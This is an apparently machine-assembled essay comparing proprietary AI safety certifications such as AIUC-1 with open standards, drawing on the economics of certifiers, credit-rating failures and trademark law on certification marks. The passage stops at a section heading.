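# Proprietary Branding versus Open Standards for AI Safety Procedures

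## What parts of a safety procedure can be owned?

AI companies, auditors and standards bodies have begun to publish named procedures for keeping AI systems safe. A procedure may be a set of tests for dangerous behaviour, a rule about when a human must approve an action, or an audit of how a company manages risk. Sometimes one firm invents the procedure, brands it and decides who may use the brand. Sometimes a committee that anyone can join publishes it as a standard, and any competent inspector can check whether a company meets it. A certification mark, such as the letters UL on electrical goods, falls between the two, because one organisation owns it but many manufacturers display it once their products meet the organisation's criteria. The difference matters to buyers, insurers and regulators, who can rarely examine an AI system themselves. They depend on assurance, meaning evidence from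 an independent party that a claim is true, and the owner of a procedure has considerable influence over who may supply that evidence.

In May 2026, Fieldguide, a San Francisco company that sells AI software to accounting firms, announced that its AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work with little supervision) had earned a certificate named AIUC-1 (Fieldguide, 2026). According to the company, the certification "validates that Fieldguide's AI agents operate safely" in high-stakes audit work. A customer will take this to mean that the agents are certified safe. How much it should reassure them depends on who wrote the requirements, who owns the name, who did the testing, who issued the certificate and who checks the tester.

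### One certificate, five questions

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1 in 2025. Lenny Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, counts more than fifty controls in it, aimed at risks such as prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions that hijack an agent. In everyday use, a standard is any written set of requirements or methods against which someone can check a product, process or organisation, and AIUC-1 is one. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses a stricter definition from an international guide: a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". AIUC consults a consortium of corporate security chiefs, but in Zeltser's view it calls AIUC-1 a standard on its own authority. An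 open standard must also be one that interested parties can help write, anyone can obtain, and any competent certifier can use. Anyone can read AIUC-1 online, but only AIUC issues certificates against it, so it is not an open standard.

American law has two categories for names like these. Under the U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 1127* (2023), a trademark is a word, name or symbol that a seller uses to distinguish its goods from other people's and to show where they come from. A certification mark is used by someone other than its owner to certify the quality, accuracy, origin or some other characteristic of that person's goods or services. "Fieldguide" functions as a trademark because it identifies whose software this is. "AIUC-1" functions as a certification mark, whatever registration AIUC holds for it, because AIUC controls the mark and Fieldguide displays it. The owner of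 a certification mark has legal duties that an ordinary trademark owner does not, including a duty not to sell the certified goods itself.

Fieldguide credited Schellman, a large cybersecurity auditor, with conducting the certification, but Schellman (2026) had described a smaller role three months earlier. In that account, AIUC runs the technical evaluations and issues the certificate, while Schellman gathers audit evidence and writes the detailed reports. The evaluations test an agent in thousands of hostile scenarios, and AIUC repeats them every quarter.

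Testing and certifying are separate acts even when one organisation performs both. Carnahan and Phelps explain that a test yields information about whether a product meets the requirements. Someone must then decide whether the evidence is good enough and put their name to that decision. The certification body is the organisation that audits or tests an applicant and issues the certificate. For AIUC-1, AIUC and Schellman share this role.

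The last part is the check on the tester. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines accreditation as formal recognition by an independent body that a certification body operates according to international standards. In most countries a national accreditation body does this work. For AIUC-1, AIUC itself accredits the auditors. Schellman, one of those auditors, also certifies companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI risks, and ANAB, a US accreditation body, oversees that work. So Schellman sells two AI certificates, but a body with no stake in the scheme has examined its competence for only one of them. In its AIUC-1 announcement, Schellman used "accredited" in the headline and "authorized", the more exact word, in the text.

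The accord that the White House released on 29 September 2026 has the same gap. Under it, AI developers are to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess their safeguards. Schellman's chief executive, Desai (2026), complained in *Schellman CEO* that the accord never defines who qualifies to do the assessments or what independence requires. Desai's business sells accredited audits and would gain from a stricter rule, but the complaint is fair because two developers could honour the same commitment with checks of very different rigour.

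The scheme owner sits above these layers. It sets a certification scheme's criteria and rules and usually owns its mark. A draft of ISO/IEC 17067, an international text on such schemes, lists their development, management, maintenance and integrity as the scheme owner's responsibilities. AIUC owns the AIUC-1 scheme and also holds most of the layers beneath it.

### An open text under a private name

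One organisation does not have to own every layer. Two older schemes, the Wi-Fi CERTIFIED logo on wireless equipment and the ISO 9001 international standard for quality management, divide the layers in quite different ways.

| Layer | AIUC-1 | Wi-Fi CERTIFIED | ISO 9001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | AIUC, with a consortium | IEEE for the radio specification, Wi-Fi Alliance for the test plans | ISO |
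| Name | AIUC | Wi-Fi Alliance | ISO owns "ISO", but each certifier puts its own logo on the certificate |
| Testing or audit | AIUC tests, an authorised auditor collects evidence | An independent laboratory of the applicant's choice | A certification body of the applicant's choice |
| Certificate | AIUC | Wi-Fi Alliance | The certification body |
| Check on the tester | AIUC | Wi-Fi Alliance | An accreditation body, if the certifier applies to one |

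IEEE, an international association of engineers, publishes the 802.11 specifications, which set out how wireless devices exchange data by radio. Interested engineers can join the working group, anyone can obtain the text, and manufacturers can build to it without a certificate. But the Wi-Fi name and logo belong to the Wi-Fi Alliance, a non-profit association of companies in the industry, which launched its certification programme in March 2000. Its label for a recent generation of equipment, Wi-Fi CERTIFIED 7, is based on IEEE's 802.11be.

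The Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Process Overview* (2020) sets out the steps for getting the logo. A manufacturer first joins the Alliance, then applies for an identification number, picks a laboratory from the authorised list, agrees a price and sends in two samples. It may not alter the product once testing begins. The laboratory reports to both the manufacturer and the Alliance, and its report must state that certification is not yet complete. Alliance staff review the results and check that the company's membership is in good standing before granting the certificate and the right to use the logo. The laboratories, which include SGS and TÜV Rheinland, are separate businesses that set their own fees, but the Alliance trains their staff and makes the final decision on every product.

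According to the Wi-Fi Alliance's *Certification Overview* (2020), the laboratories work from the Alliance's own test plans, and a device has to work with every piece of equipment in a specified test bed. Checks of conformance to published specifications are "limited", so the laboratories mostly do not test whether a device obeys the IEEE text. A buyer can therefore infer from the logo that the device will connect to other certified devices and that it met the Alliance's security requirements when tested, but not that it follows every part of 802.11. The Alliance wrote a second set of requirements because its mark serves different needs from the open standard.

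The Alliance used that position to require every product seeking certification from 1 July 2020 to support WPA3, a newer security protocol. An owner can make such a change on one date for the whole market. The Alliance also ties the mark to membership, so a company that falls out of good standing loses the right to use it. *Certification mark applications*, from the US Patent and Trademark Office, explains that use of a certification mark does not require membership, so this rule is the Alliance's own choice.

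ISO owns the text of ISO 9001 but leaves certification to others. Private certification bodies audit companies against the standard and issue certificates under their own names and logos, and ISO bars anyone from using its logo in connection with certification. ISO acknowledges in *How to become a certification body* that the public sometimes mistakes a certificate that refers to ISO 9001 for one issued by ISO. Accreditation of certification bodies is voluntary, so a company can hold a certificate from a body that no outsider has examined. ISO advises customers to check whether a certifier is accredited, but adds that an unaccredited one is not necessarily bad.

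A text can exist without a certificate, but an organisation that lets everyone use its text gives up much of its power over what they do with it. ISO wrote ISO 26000, on social responsibility, as guidance and declared that any certification against it would be a misuse. According to a notice from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2010), ISO urged certification bodies not to offer such certificates and asked for reports of any that did. It could do little else besides protect its ISO trademarks, because it controls neither the certifiers nor the bodies that accredit them.

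### Three ways to divide the layers

Many combinations are possible, but the disputes over AI safety procedures mostly concern three.

A firm can keep control of an entire safety procedure by writing it, trademarking its name, applying it to its own products and choosing which results to publish. The best reason to do this is speed, because the people who build a system are often the first to learn of a new failure and can rewrite their own procedure within days. There is also a case for letting procedures vary while the science is young, since a bad test is easier to drop when only one firm uses it. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes it as still notoriously difficult to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what the assessors want. But the Center also argues that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest,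 and a firm that assesses its own work has an obvious one.

With a single-owner certification mark, one organisation sets the criteria and licenses others to display the mark. The main advantage is that one party is clearly responsible for what the mark means. The owner can tighten the criteria for everyone at once, as the Wi-Fi Alliance did with WPA3, and can withdraw the mark from a firm that stops meeting them. The drawback is that an owner who becomes lax, or who earns more by approving applicants, damages the credibility of every certificate in the scheme.

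The remaining model is an open standard with many certifiers, as with ISO 9001. It can spread widely because a competent body in any country can start checking companies against the text without asking a rival for a licence, and the text remains usable if any one certifier fails. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards for signing in without passwords, makes a version of this case in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He argues that agents that shop on people's behalf need shared open standards for proving that a human authorised the purchase. The model's weakness is that applicants can shop around among certifiers who compete for their fees.

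Wi-Fi fits two of these models at once because its technical standard is open but a single organization owns its trademark. Whether "Wi-Fi" is open or proprietary depends on whether one means the standard or the trademark, and the same goes for AI safety procedures.

### What it takes to spread trustworthy oversight

An arrangement spreads trustworthy oversight only if many organisations adopt it, it changes what they do, and outsiders can check the resulting claims. It can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others.

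Companies have adopted the AIUC-1 certificate quickly since it launched in 2025. By August 2026, when KPMG (2026) became the first of the four largest accounting firms to earn one, the holders already included the AI companies Harvey, Cursor and Lovable. These are well-funded firms, however, and Desai warns that an expensive process would exclude smaller developers. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US telecommunications agency NTIA thought a voluntary certificate, if rigorous and independent enough, could push companies to compete on trustworthiness. It also recorded the worry that compulsory certification or licensing before release would favour the companies that already dominate the market.

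Change in practice is harder to establish, because a company can hold a certificate without changing its daily work, which researchers call decoupling. There is rough evidence that Wi-Fi certification does change products before they are sold. The Wi-Fi Alliance estimates that half of all products need a second round of testing, and its sample schedule gives manufacturers about two weeks between rounds to fix the faults the laboratory found. KPMG reported that its agent platform went through more than 900 technical tests, but gave no figure for failures and described no repairs, so a reader cannot tell whether certification changed the product. The effect also depends on the kind of standard. ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are management-system standards, which cover how an organisation runs its processes. Anda Bologa, writing for the policy institute CEPA, notes that a certificate of this sort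 does not guarantee that a chatbot will give accurate answers.

Finally, outsiders need a place to look up certifications and enough detail to learn something from them. The Wi-Fi Alliance lists certified products on its website unless the manufacturer opts out, but it keeps the itemised test results confidential. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that runs a public registry of security credentials called STAR, announced that companies could add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries. The registry is therefore run by a different organisation from the one that issues the certificate, although the Cloud Security Alliance helped to develop AIUC-1. Customers can learn from the registry that a certificate exists, but finding out what it covers takes more work. Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit for certification,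 with which tools and data. Carnahan and Phelps illustrate the problem with a coffee pot, which a standard cannot show to be electrically safe if it covers the cord but not the heating element. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the auditor examined, because the certified agent may not be the one they are about to use.

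## When does a label tell a buyer anything?

A buyer has to ask which agent the auditor examined because the vendor knows things about its product that the buyer cannot see. Economists call this information asymmetry, and *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) is their classic account of the damage it does. In the used car market, an owner knows from driving a car whether it is good or a lemon, but a buyer cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. Owners of good cars then keep them, the average car for sale gets worse, and buyers offer less.

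Akerlof shows that this can go on until nothing sells. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner, so every sale would benefit both sides. At a price of 1, only owners whose cars are worth 1 or less to them will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which buyers value at 0.75, so nobody pays 1. Any other price fails in the same way. An AI vendor that spends heavily on safety testing is like the owner of a good car. If customers cannot tell its agent from a careless rival's, the testing raises its costs without letting it charge more.

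Akerlof lists some remedies that markets have found. A guarantee leaves the risk with the seller, a brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again, and a licence or diploma certifies a skill the buyer cannot judge. Akerlof also warns that the institutions offering such remedies tend to be few and large, so they can gather power "with ill consequences of their own".

### How much a certificate adds

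A certificate helps a buyer only if sound vendors are more likely to get it than unsound ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much it helps. Suppose 60 of every 100 vendors are sound, and a strict certifier passes 90% of sound vendors and 10% of unsound ones (all figures here are illustrative). If all 100 apply, 54 sound vendors and 4 unsound ones get certificates, so a buyer who sees a certificate can be about 93% confident that the vendor is sound (54 out of 58). If a lax certifier passes 98% of sound vendors and 80% of unsound ones, about 59 sound vendors and 32 unsound ones get certificates, and the buyer's confidence rises only from 60% to about 65%.

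The lax certifier has issued 91 certificates, and the strict one has issued 58. A long list of holders is therefore poor evidence that a mark means much, and a buyer learns little about how strict AIUC-1 is from how quickly companies adopted it.

How much a label tells a buyer also depends on who applies for it. If only 10 vendors in 100 were sound, the strict certifier would pass 9 sound ones and 9 unsound ones, so a certified vendor would have only an even chance of being sound. The share of sound vendors could easily be that low for a new kind of product whose makers are still learning how to make it safe.

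Buyers also seldom know a certifier's pass rates. If they think a certificate is equally likely to have come from the strict body or the lax one, their confidence on seeing it is about 79%. The strict certifier gets less credit than it deserves and the lax one gets more, the same problem Akerlof described for used cars.

A vendor with no certificate is harder to interpret. In *Certification Design with Common Values*, Asseyer and Weksler cite papers from 1978 to 1981 that make an "unraveling" argument. The highest-quality sellers gain the most from proving their quality, so they do. Buyers then think worse of everyone who stays silent, which pushes the next best sellers to show proof too, and so on until only the worst have nothing to show. The argument works if proof is cheap. If a certificate is expensive, some sound but small vendors will go without, and buyers who treat a missing label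 as a bad sign will misjudge them.

### Why a certifier would turn anyone down

A certifier collects fees from applicants, and applicants like to pass. What holds it back is the business it would lose if buyers stopped believing it. Let m be the profit it earns in each period while buyers trust it. Let d be the discount factor, meaning the value today of one unit of profit due a period from now. Its future profits are then worth m × d + m × d² + ..., which adds up to m × d/(1−d). Let g be the one-off gain from passing applicants it ought to fail, whether through extra fees or skipped work, and let p be the chance that the lax pass comes to light and ends the business. The certifier does better by staying honest if

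p × m × d/(1−d) ≥ g

With d = 0.9, the multiplier d/(1−d) is 9. The table shows what follows for a few illustrative values.

| Profit per period (m) | Chance that laxity ends the business (p) | Expected loss | Gain from laxity (g) | Does honesty pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 36 | 25 | Yes |
| 20 | 0.1 | 18 | 25 | No |
| 10 | 0.2 | 18 | 25 | No |
| 10 | 0.3 | 27 | 25 | Yes |

In the third row, competition has halved the certifier's profit, and honesty no longer pays even though the chance of exposure is the same as in the first row. The fourth row shows that better detection can make up for the lost profit. Patience also matters, because lowering d to 0.8 cuts the multiplier from 9 to 4, and then even the certifier in the top row would cheat. A certifier whose owners plan to sell it in two years may behave as if its d were low.

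Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, models the same trade-off in a full market. In each period a new producer arrives with one item, whose quality, between 0 and 1, only that producer knows. The certifier charges a fee to inspect the item and report its true quality, but it can also offer the producer a false top grade for a bribe. Buyers discover the quality once they use the item, and after a single false grade they never believe that certifier again. A false grade is therefore certain to be exposed, so the condition for honesty is the one above with p = 1.

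Strausz finds that the fee that best protects honesty is higher than the one a monopolist would choose for profit alone. A high fee deters some decent producers from applying, so the average uncertified item is better and sells for more. A poor producer then has less to gain from a false grade and will pay a smaller bribe. But the effect can be slight. If inspection costs nothing and the certifier gets only half the value of a bribe, Strausz's formulas give a monopolist's fee of 0.25, which keeps the certifier honest if d is at least 0.75. The fee that best protects honesty, about 0.29, lowers that threshold by less than 0.01. Splitting the market has a much larger effect, raising the threshold to about 0.86 for each of two certifiers that share the work equally at a fee of 0.25.

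A certifier with more future work has more to lose by cheating, so it can stay honest at a lower fee. Strausz therefore describes honest certification as a natural monopoly, a service that one supplier can provide more cheaply than several. The same reasoning explains why producers hire an outsider at all. A certifier that serves many producers risks all their future fees each time it cheats, but it can collect only one bribe at a time.

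In the same model, a producer that sells in every period can keep buyers' trust in its own trademark without a certifier if d is at least two-thirds. If ten producers take turns, each selling once in ten periods, the threshold rises to about 0.96. A firm that sells constantly can therefore vouch for itself if buyers learn soon after each purchase whether it told the truth, but buyers of safety procedures often will not learn this so soon.

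Strausz ends with a doubt about the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, the American law that separated auditing from consulting after the energy company Enron collapsed and brought down its auditor, Andersen. The law cuts an honest auditor's future income, which by this reasoning weakens the motive to stay honest. But in Strausz's own account of Enron, the lucrative consulting work was allegedly the bribe. Separating auditing from consulting therefore lowers both m and g, and the model alone does not determine which falls further.

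### An honest certifier may still reveal little

A certifier can tell the truth and still tell buyers almost nothing about quality. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, finds that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality clears some minimum, and that it can keep a large share of the gains from trade. Strausz's goods illustrate why. If inspection is free, a certifier that reports exact quality can earn at most 0.125 per item on average, because producers of poor goods do not apply. If it instead gives every applicant the same pass, and buyers assume an item without one is worthless, every producer has to apply and the certifier can charge almost 0.5, the value of the average item. Buyers pay that average value, just as they would with no certifier.

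Lizzeri also finds that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. This seems to contradict Strausz, but the two models make different assumptions. In Lizzeri's model, certifiers commit in advance to a disclosure rule and keep to it, so they can compete only by offering more information. In Strausz's, certifiers can break their word, and competition shrinks the profits that stop them from doing so. Whether competition improves a label therefore depends on whether someone can hold certifiers to their published method.

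Vague labels can be useful too. Pollrich and Wagner, in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, argue that a certifier which reveals less precise information is harder to capture, because an imprecise report limits the feasible bribes. Many real marks are imprecise. *Coarse Grades*, a paper on how certifiers report quality, notes that Underwriters Laboratories and similar bodies give a pass or fail and usually keep the exact results confidential, as the Wi-Fi Alliance does. American appliances can carry both a vague label and a precise one. The voluntary Energy Star mark shows only that a product met a standard for low energy use, while the compulsory EnergyGuide label gives the product's energy use and expected cost. Even a pass mark can raise quality before the sale. In Albano and Lizzeri (2001), *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, the presence of a certifier gives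 sellers a reason to make better goods, though quality still falls short of what fully informed buyers would get.

### Shopping for a yes

When there are several certifiers, an applicant can choose among them, which economists call forum shopping. In *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006), a tougher certifier is less likely to approve a product, but buyers trust its approval more. The applicant's best choice is the most lenient certifier that buyers will still believe.

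Suppose a product's value to its users combines a part they can see, a hidden part that only the certifier can assess, and any concessions, such as a lower price. Again as an illustration, let the hidden part lie anywhere between −10 and 10. A product whose visible value is −2 needs only a lenient certifier that rejects the worst fifth of cases, because the products it passes have an average hidden value of 2, enough to offset the −2. A product whose visible value is −6 needs a certifier that passes only 40% of cases. Alternatively, its owner can offer users concessions worth 4 and use the lenient certifier. A product that users already like needs no real scrutiny. Firms with the best reputations therefore have the least reason to seek a demanding mark, while a little-known firm may have to get one.

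Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, tested the idea on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards, most of them in computing, telecommunications and electronics. Bodies that leaned towards technology owners asked them for fewer concessions, as the model implies. The pattern was weaker in fields with few competing bodies. The study covered only surviving organisations and their written rules, which courts do not always enforce. Still, it is some evidence that applicants and standards bodies sort themselves in this way.

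Lerner and Tirole assume that users know how lenient each certifier is. A certificate is less informative if they don't, or if they never hear about failed attempts. The strict certifier in the earlier example passes 90% of sound vendors and 10% of unsound ones. If there are several equally strict certifiers, each making its own independent mistakes, a vendor that fails with one can try the next. Even if no certifier takes a bribe, the buyer's confidence in a certificate falls from 93% with one certifier to 89% with two, 79% with five and 70% with ten, which is not far above the figure for the lax certifier.

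The damage would be smaller if certifiers published their refusals, since buyers could then count them. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) explain in *Fear of Rejection?* why certifiers may not. Sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection, so they prefer certifiers that keep refusals secret, and secrecy can also increase a certifier's market power.

### Credit ratings and the crisis of 2008

The best-known failure of this kind involved credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay a debt, with AAA as the top grade. Investors once paid for ratings. In the early 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers of the debt instead, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. This arrangement, in which the party being judged chooses and pays its judge, is called issuer pays, and most certification schemes use it too.

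The conflict of interest became dangerous when banks began to bundle risky home loans into securities on a huge scale. Lending to borrowers with weak credit rose from $65 billion in 1995 to about $600 billion in 2006, according to figures collected in *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2009). An agency typically received its fee only if it issued the rating, so a bank that disliked a proposed grade could go elsewhere. In a sample that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined, twelve banks arranged 80% of the deals, so an agency that upset one of them could lose a lot of future work. An analyst at one agency wrote in an April 2007 email that an investment "could be structured by cows and we would rate it".

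The combined annual revenue of the three largest credit rating agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, rose from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. Its report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that Moody's and S&P each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007, and that by 2010 they had cut many of the AAA ratings to junk.

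How much of this was corruption rather than error is still disputed. The Senate report cites evidence that analysts at both firms knew of the growing risks. S&P replied, in HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a 'key cause' of the financial crisis*, that its downgrades reflected, rather than caused, an unprecedented deterioration in credit. A 2009 study by Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, summarised by Bolton and colleagues, found that the agencies' ratings were associated with signs of incentive problems, but found no overall systematic decline in standards. The official inquiry's majority called the agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", but four members of the inquiry dissented, as Rusch notes in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*.

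The rating agencies are an awkward case for the idea that high margins keep certifiers honest. Moody's had operating margins above 50% for six years running, and the industry was about as concentrated as Strausz's argument favors. The problem was p, which depends on both the chance that someone discovers the laxity and the chance that buyers can then leave. Discovery was slow because loans can take years to go bad, and rising house prices hid the mistakes for a while. Leaving was hard because regulations required many banks, insurers and pension funds to hold assets rated highly by agencies that the SEC had designated. The Senate report, published in 2011, still put the three agencies' share at about 98% of all ratings. Andersen, by contrast, lost its clients after Enron because they had other auditors to go to.

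Bolton and colleagues add naive investors, who take ratings at face value. In their model, an agency reports honestly only if its fee stays below the product of its precision, the chance that a bad investment defaults, and the agency's future profits. This is the honesty condition in different notation. A larger share of naive investors raises the fee an agency can earn from an inflated rating. Ratings should therefore inflate in booms, when investors are less careful and inflated ratings seem unlikely to be exposed.

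Their results on competition are mixed. If competition doesn't change how honest agencies are, two are worse than one, because the issuer can hide a bad rating and show the good one to naive investors. But two honest agencies are better than one that inflates everything, and a second agency also reduces the profit from inflating. Rivalry can therefore lower g as well as m, which the simple calculation with halved profits leaves out.

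They also examine remedies. In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, persuaded the three agencies to charge for their initial analysis up front. In the model this removes the agencies' reason to lie, but issuers can still hide ratings they dislike. Requiring agencies to publish every rating they produce stops that too, though issuers then buy only one rating. An agency that is paid whatever rating it gives may also stop investing in good analysis, and the authors concede that this could destroy the market for ratings. Congress made a much smaller change. Paul Kanjorski, who helped write the credit-rating section of the 2010 reform law, told the Center for Public Integrity that the change had been "minuscule".

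Fitch's growth gives some direct evidence of how a new rival affects established rating agencies. Its share of American corporate bond ratings rose from around 10% to about a third in the decade after the mid-1990s, with faster growth in some industries than in others. In *Reputation and competition*, Becker and Milbourn (2009) found that in industries where Fitch gained more market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings tracked bond yields less closely. In the final version, published in 2011, they add that ratings also became worse at predicting default.

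The finding may not generalize. A 2008 study cited by Becker and Milbourn found that insurer ratings became more informative when S&P entered a market where A.M. Best had been the only agency. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers government debt from 2000 to 2016, finds that ratings from S&P and Moody's rose after Fitch gained share but fell after a smaller rival, DBRS, did. It also finds that regulatory pressure weakens agencies' tendency to inflate ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the effect of competition on corporate bond ratings in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*.

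One reason rivals might help is that customers can punish a bad supplier only if they can switch to another. This comes from a 2002 model by Hörner, which Becker and Milbourn contrast with their own result. In the terms used above, a rival raises p but lowers m.

### What the older labels can test

The best test of these disagreements is a market where one certifier had a monopoly until a regulator let others in. If Strausz is right, fees should fall and products should then pass more easily, unless buyers avoid the cheapest certifiers and the market returns to a single firm. If Lizzeri is right, certifiers should start to publish more than a bare pass. If Hörner is right, certifiers should behave better, because buyers who lose faith in one mark can insist on another. Electrical safety favours honest certification, because a faulty appliance can start a fire and investigators may find the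 mark on what remains.

When many certifiers check firms against the same open standard and the firms pay them, firms can shop for a lenient one. This should help certificates spread quickly, and the difference between certified and uncertified firms should shrink as they do. Accreditation should slow this only if the accreditor can tell strict certifiers from lax ones and is willing to act against the lax ones.

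Ethical labels should have the hardest time informing buyers. A coffee drinker learns nothing from the cup about the wages of the people who picked the beans, so p stays close to zero however long the buyer waits. A rich certifier therefore has as little to fear as a poor one. Economists have separately modeled competing ecolabels for such goods, and field studies of auditors can test what happens when someone other than the audited firm picks and pays the auditor.

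AI certificates cover both everyday failures and rare ones. If an agent leaks customer records or buys the wrong thing, its owner may find out within weeks, and a certifier that passed it carelessly would have to explain why. A safeguard against a rare disaster could be worthless for years without anyone noticing. The honesty condition therefore implies that a certificate should be more trustworthy on everyday failures than on rare ones, even if the same auditor checks both.

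## What does the law demand of the owner of a mark or a standard?

Buyers can seldom catch a certifier that is careless about rare failures, so a lot depends on what the law requires of it. American certification marks come under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. The U.S. Code's *Cancellation of registration* section gives four grounds on which the Patent and Trademark Office can cancel one:

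- the owner does not control how others use the mark, or cannot legitimately do so;
- the owner makes or markets goods or services that carry the mark;
- the owner lets others use the mark for purposes other than certifying;
- the owner "discriminately" refuses to certify, or to go on certifying, someone who meets its standards.

Anyone who believes the registration harms them can petition to cancel it on these grounds at any time, while many objections to an ordinary trademark expire after five years. The Federal Trade Commission can also apply to cancel it.

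The fourth ground does not apply to ordinary trademarks, whose owners can generally refuse a licence to anyone. *The Unregulated Certification Mark(et)* (Fromer, 2017) likens it to compulsory licensing. If AIUC registered AIUC-1 as a certification mark, it would risk cancellation by turning away an agent that met the criteria to please a bigger client. The law on unregistered marks is less clear. *Missing the (Certification) Mark* (Rubin, 2019) calls it an open question whether the same restrictions apply to the unregistered USDA Organic label.

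The remedy is weak, however. Rubin points out that under the Act, a wrongly refused applicant can seek to have the mark cancelled but cannot get damages or an order to certify. Alaska has declined to put its Alaska Grown mark on locally grown marijuana for fear of losing federal funds, and a grower who wants to use that mark has little reason to ask for its cancellation.

Other people affected by a bad certificate also have trouble suing. A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed a manufacturer's Lanham Act claim that a competitor had falsely labelled its light switches "UL Certified", as Kaplan and Warshafsky report in *Court Says "Lights Out" on UL Certification Lanham Act Claim*. Consumers cannot sue for false advertising under the Act. That leaves most of the policing to the owner of the mark.

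### A developer cannot certify its own models

The second ground means that an AI developer cannot register a certification mark and put it on its own models. Read literally, though, the American rule would let a developer certify other companies' models if it left its own unmarked. The European Union (2025) has a broader rule in its trade mark regulation, which bars anyone whose business supplies goods or services "of the kind certified" from owning the certification mark. A company that sells AI agents could not own an EU certification mark for AI agents, even if the mark appeared only on other companies' agents.

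Neither rule is hard to satisfy formally, because each applies only to the owner and not to the owner's members. Fromer describes how the Motion Picture Association of America (MPAA), a trade body whose members were the six major Hollywood studios, owned the certification marks for film ratings. AI developers could set up a similar association and have it certify their models.

A developer can also register the name of its own safety procedure as an ordinary trademark, and buyers may not notice that it isn't a certification mark. Adelman and Austin (2017), in *Trademarks and Private Environmental Governance*, observe that companies such as Starbucks use ordinary trademarks to advertise sustainable practices, and that consumers treat these much like certification marks. But an ordinary trademark does not commit its owner to any particular level of quality. American courts expect an owner that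 licenses its trademark to control the quality of what licensees sell under it, but the owner decides what quality to require and can change it. A developer could therefore halve the number of tests behind a trademarked procedure and keep the name.

European law is similar on this point. In *WF Gozze Frottierweberei v Verein Bremer Baumwollborse* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice considered a cotton-flower symbol that an association had registered as an ordinary trademark and licensed to textile makers. The court held that failing to periodically check the quality of licensees' goods did not make the mark invalid. But it also held that using an ordinary trademark only as a label of quality, without telling buyers who is responsible for the goods, is not "genuine use". An owner can lose a mark that it does not genuinely use.

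### How much control is enough?

A certification mark owner must control its mark, but American courts interpret this duty leniently. The leading case is *Midwest Plastic Fabricators, Inc. v. Underwriters Laboratories Inc* (1990). Midwest made plastic fittings for electrical conduit and wanted two of Underwriters Laboratories' registrations cancelled. Some UL-marked elbows had failed its expert's impact tests, and a competitor had sold pipe with counterfeit UL marks.

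On appeal, the Federal Circuit sided with UL, holding that a mark's owner need only take steps that are reasonable in the circumstances to keep the public from being misled. In 1987, UL's roughly 500 inspectors made some 438,000 inspections in 38,900 factories, about eleven per factory. UL issued over 9 billion labels that year, roughly 20,000 for every inspection. The court did not expect the system to be foolproof. When the counterfeits came to light, UL's own staff inspected all of the competitor's conduit, and the court counted that in UL's favour.

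Midwest's test results carried little weight because plastic conduit grows brittle with age and sunlight, and the tests did not account for either. UL's standard for elbows also did not require an impact test. Someone challenging an AI certificate would similarly have to show that they had tested the certified version in the certified configuration, which is difficult if the vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight. But rerunning an automated test costs far less than visiting a factory, so a court could reasonably expect an AI certifier to check more often than UL did.

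Midwest also argued that the mark on a product was the manufacturer's declaration, not UL's, that the product complied. UL agreed, and the court accepted this because the statute does not require the mark's owner to test the goods itself or vouch for them to the public. A mark on an AI agent may likewise be the vendor's own promise that the agent still meets the criteria.

The EU asks owners to put more in writing. *Regulations of Use (RoU)*, a checklist from the EU's trademark office (EUIPO), tells applicants to describe how often they will test, who will do it and what would trigger extra checks. Spot checks are acceptable, and outside specialists can do them. Applicants must also declare that they do not supply what they certify.

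| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who may not own the mark | A firm that makes or markets the goods or services that carry it | A firm that supplies goods or services of the kind certified |
| What the owner files | Its standards, with no fixed level of detail | Rules on certified characteristics, tests, supervision and sanctions |
| Changing the criteria | The owner may not materially alter the registered statement, but can change the details beneath it | Amended rules take legal effect only when the trademark register records them |
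| Refusing a qualified applicant | A ground for cancellation | Not a separate ground for revocation, though the office can reject rules that discriminate without good reason |
| Certifying where a product comes from | Allowed | Not allowed |

### Vague criteria and uneven decisions

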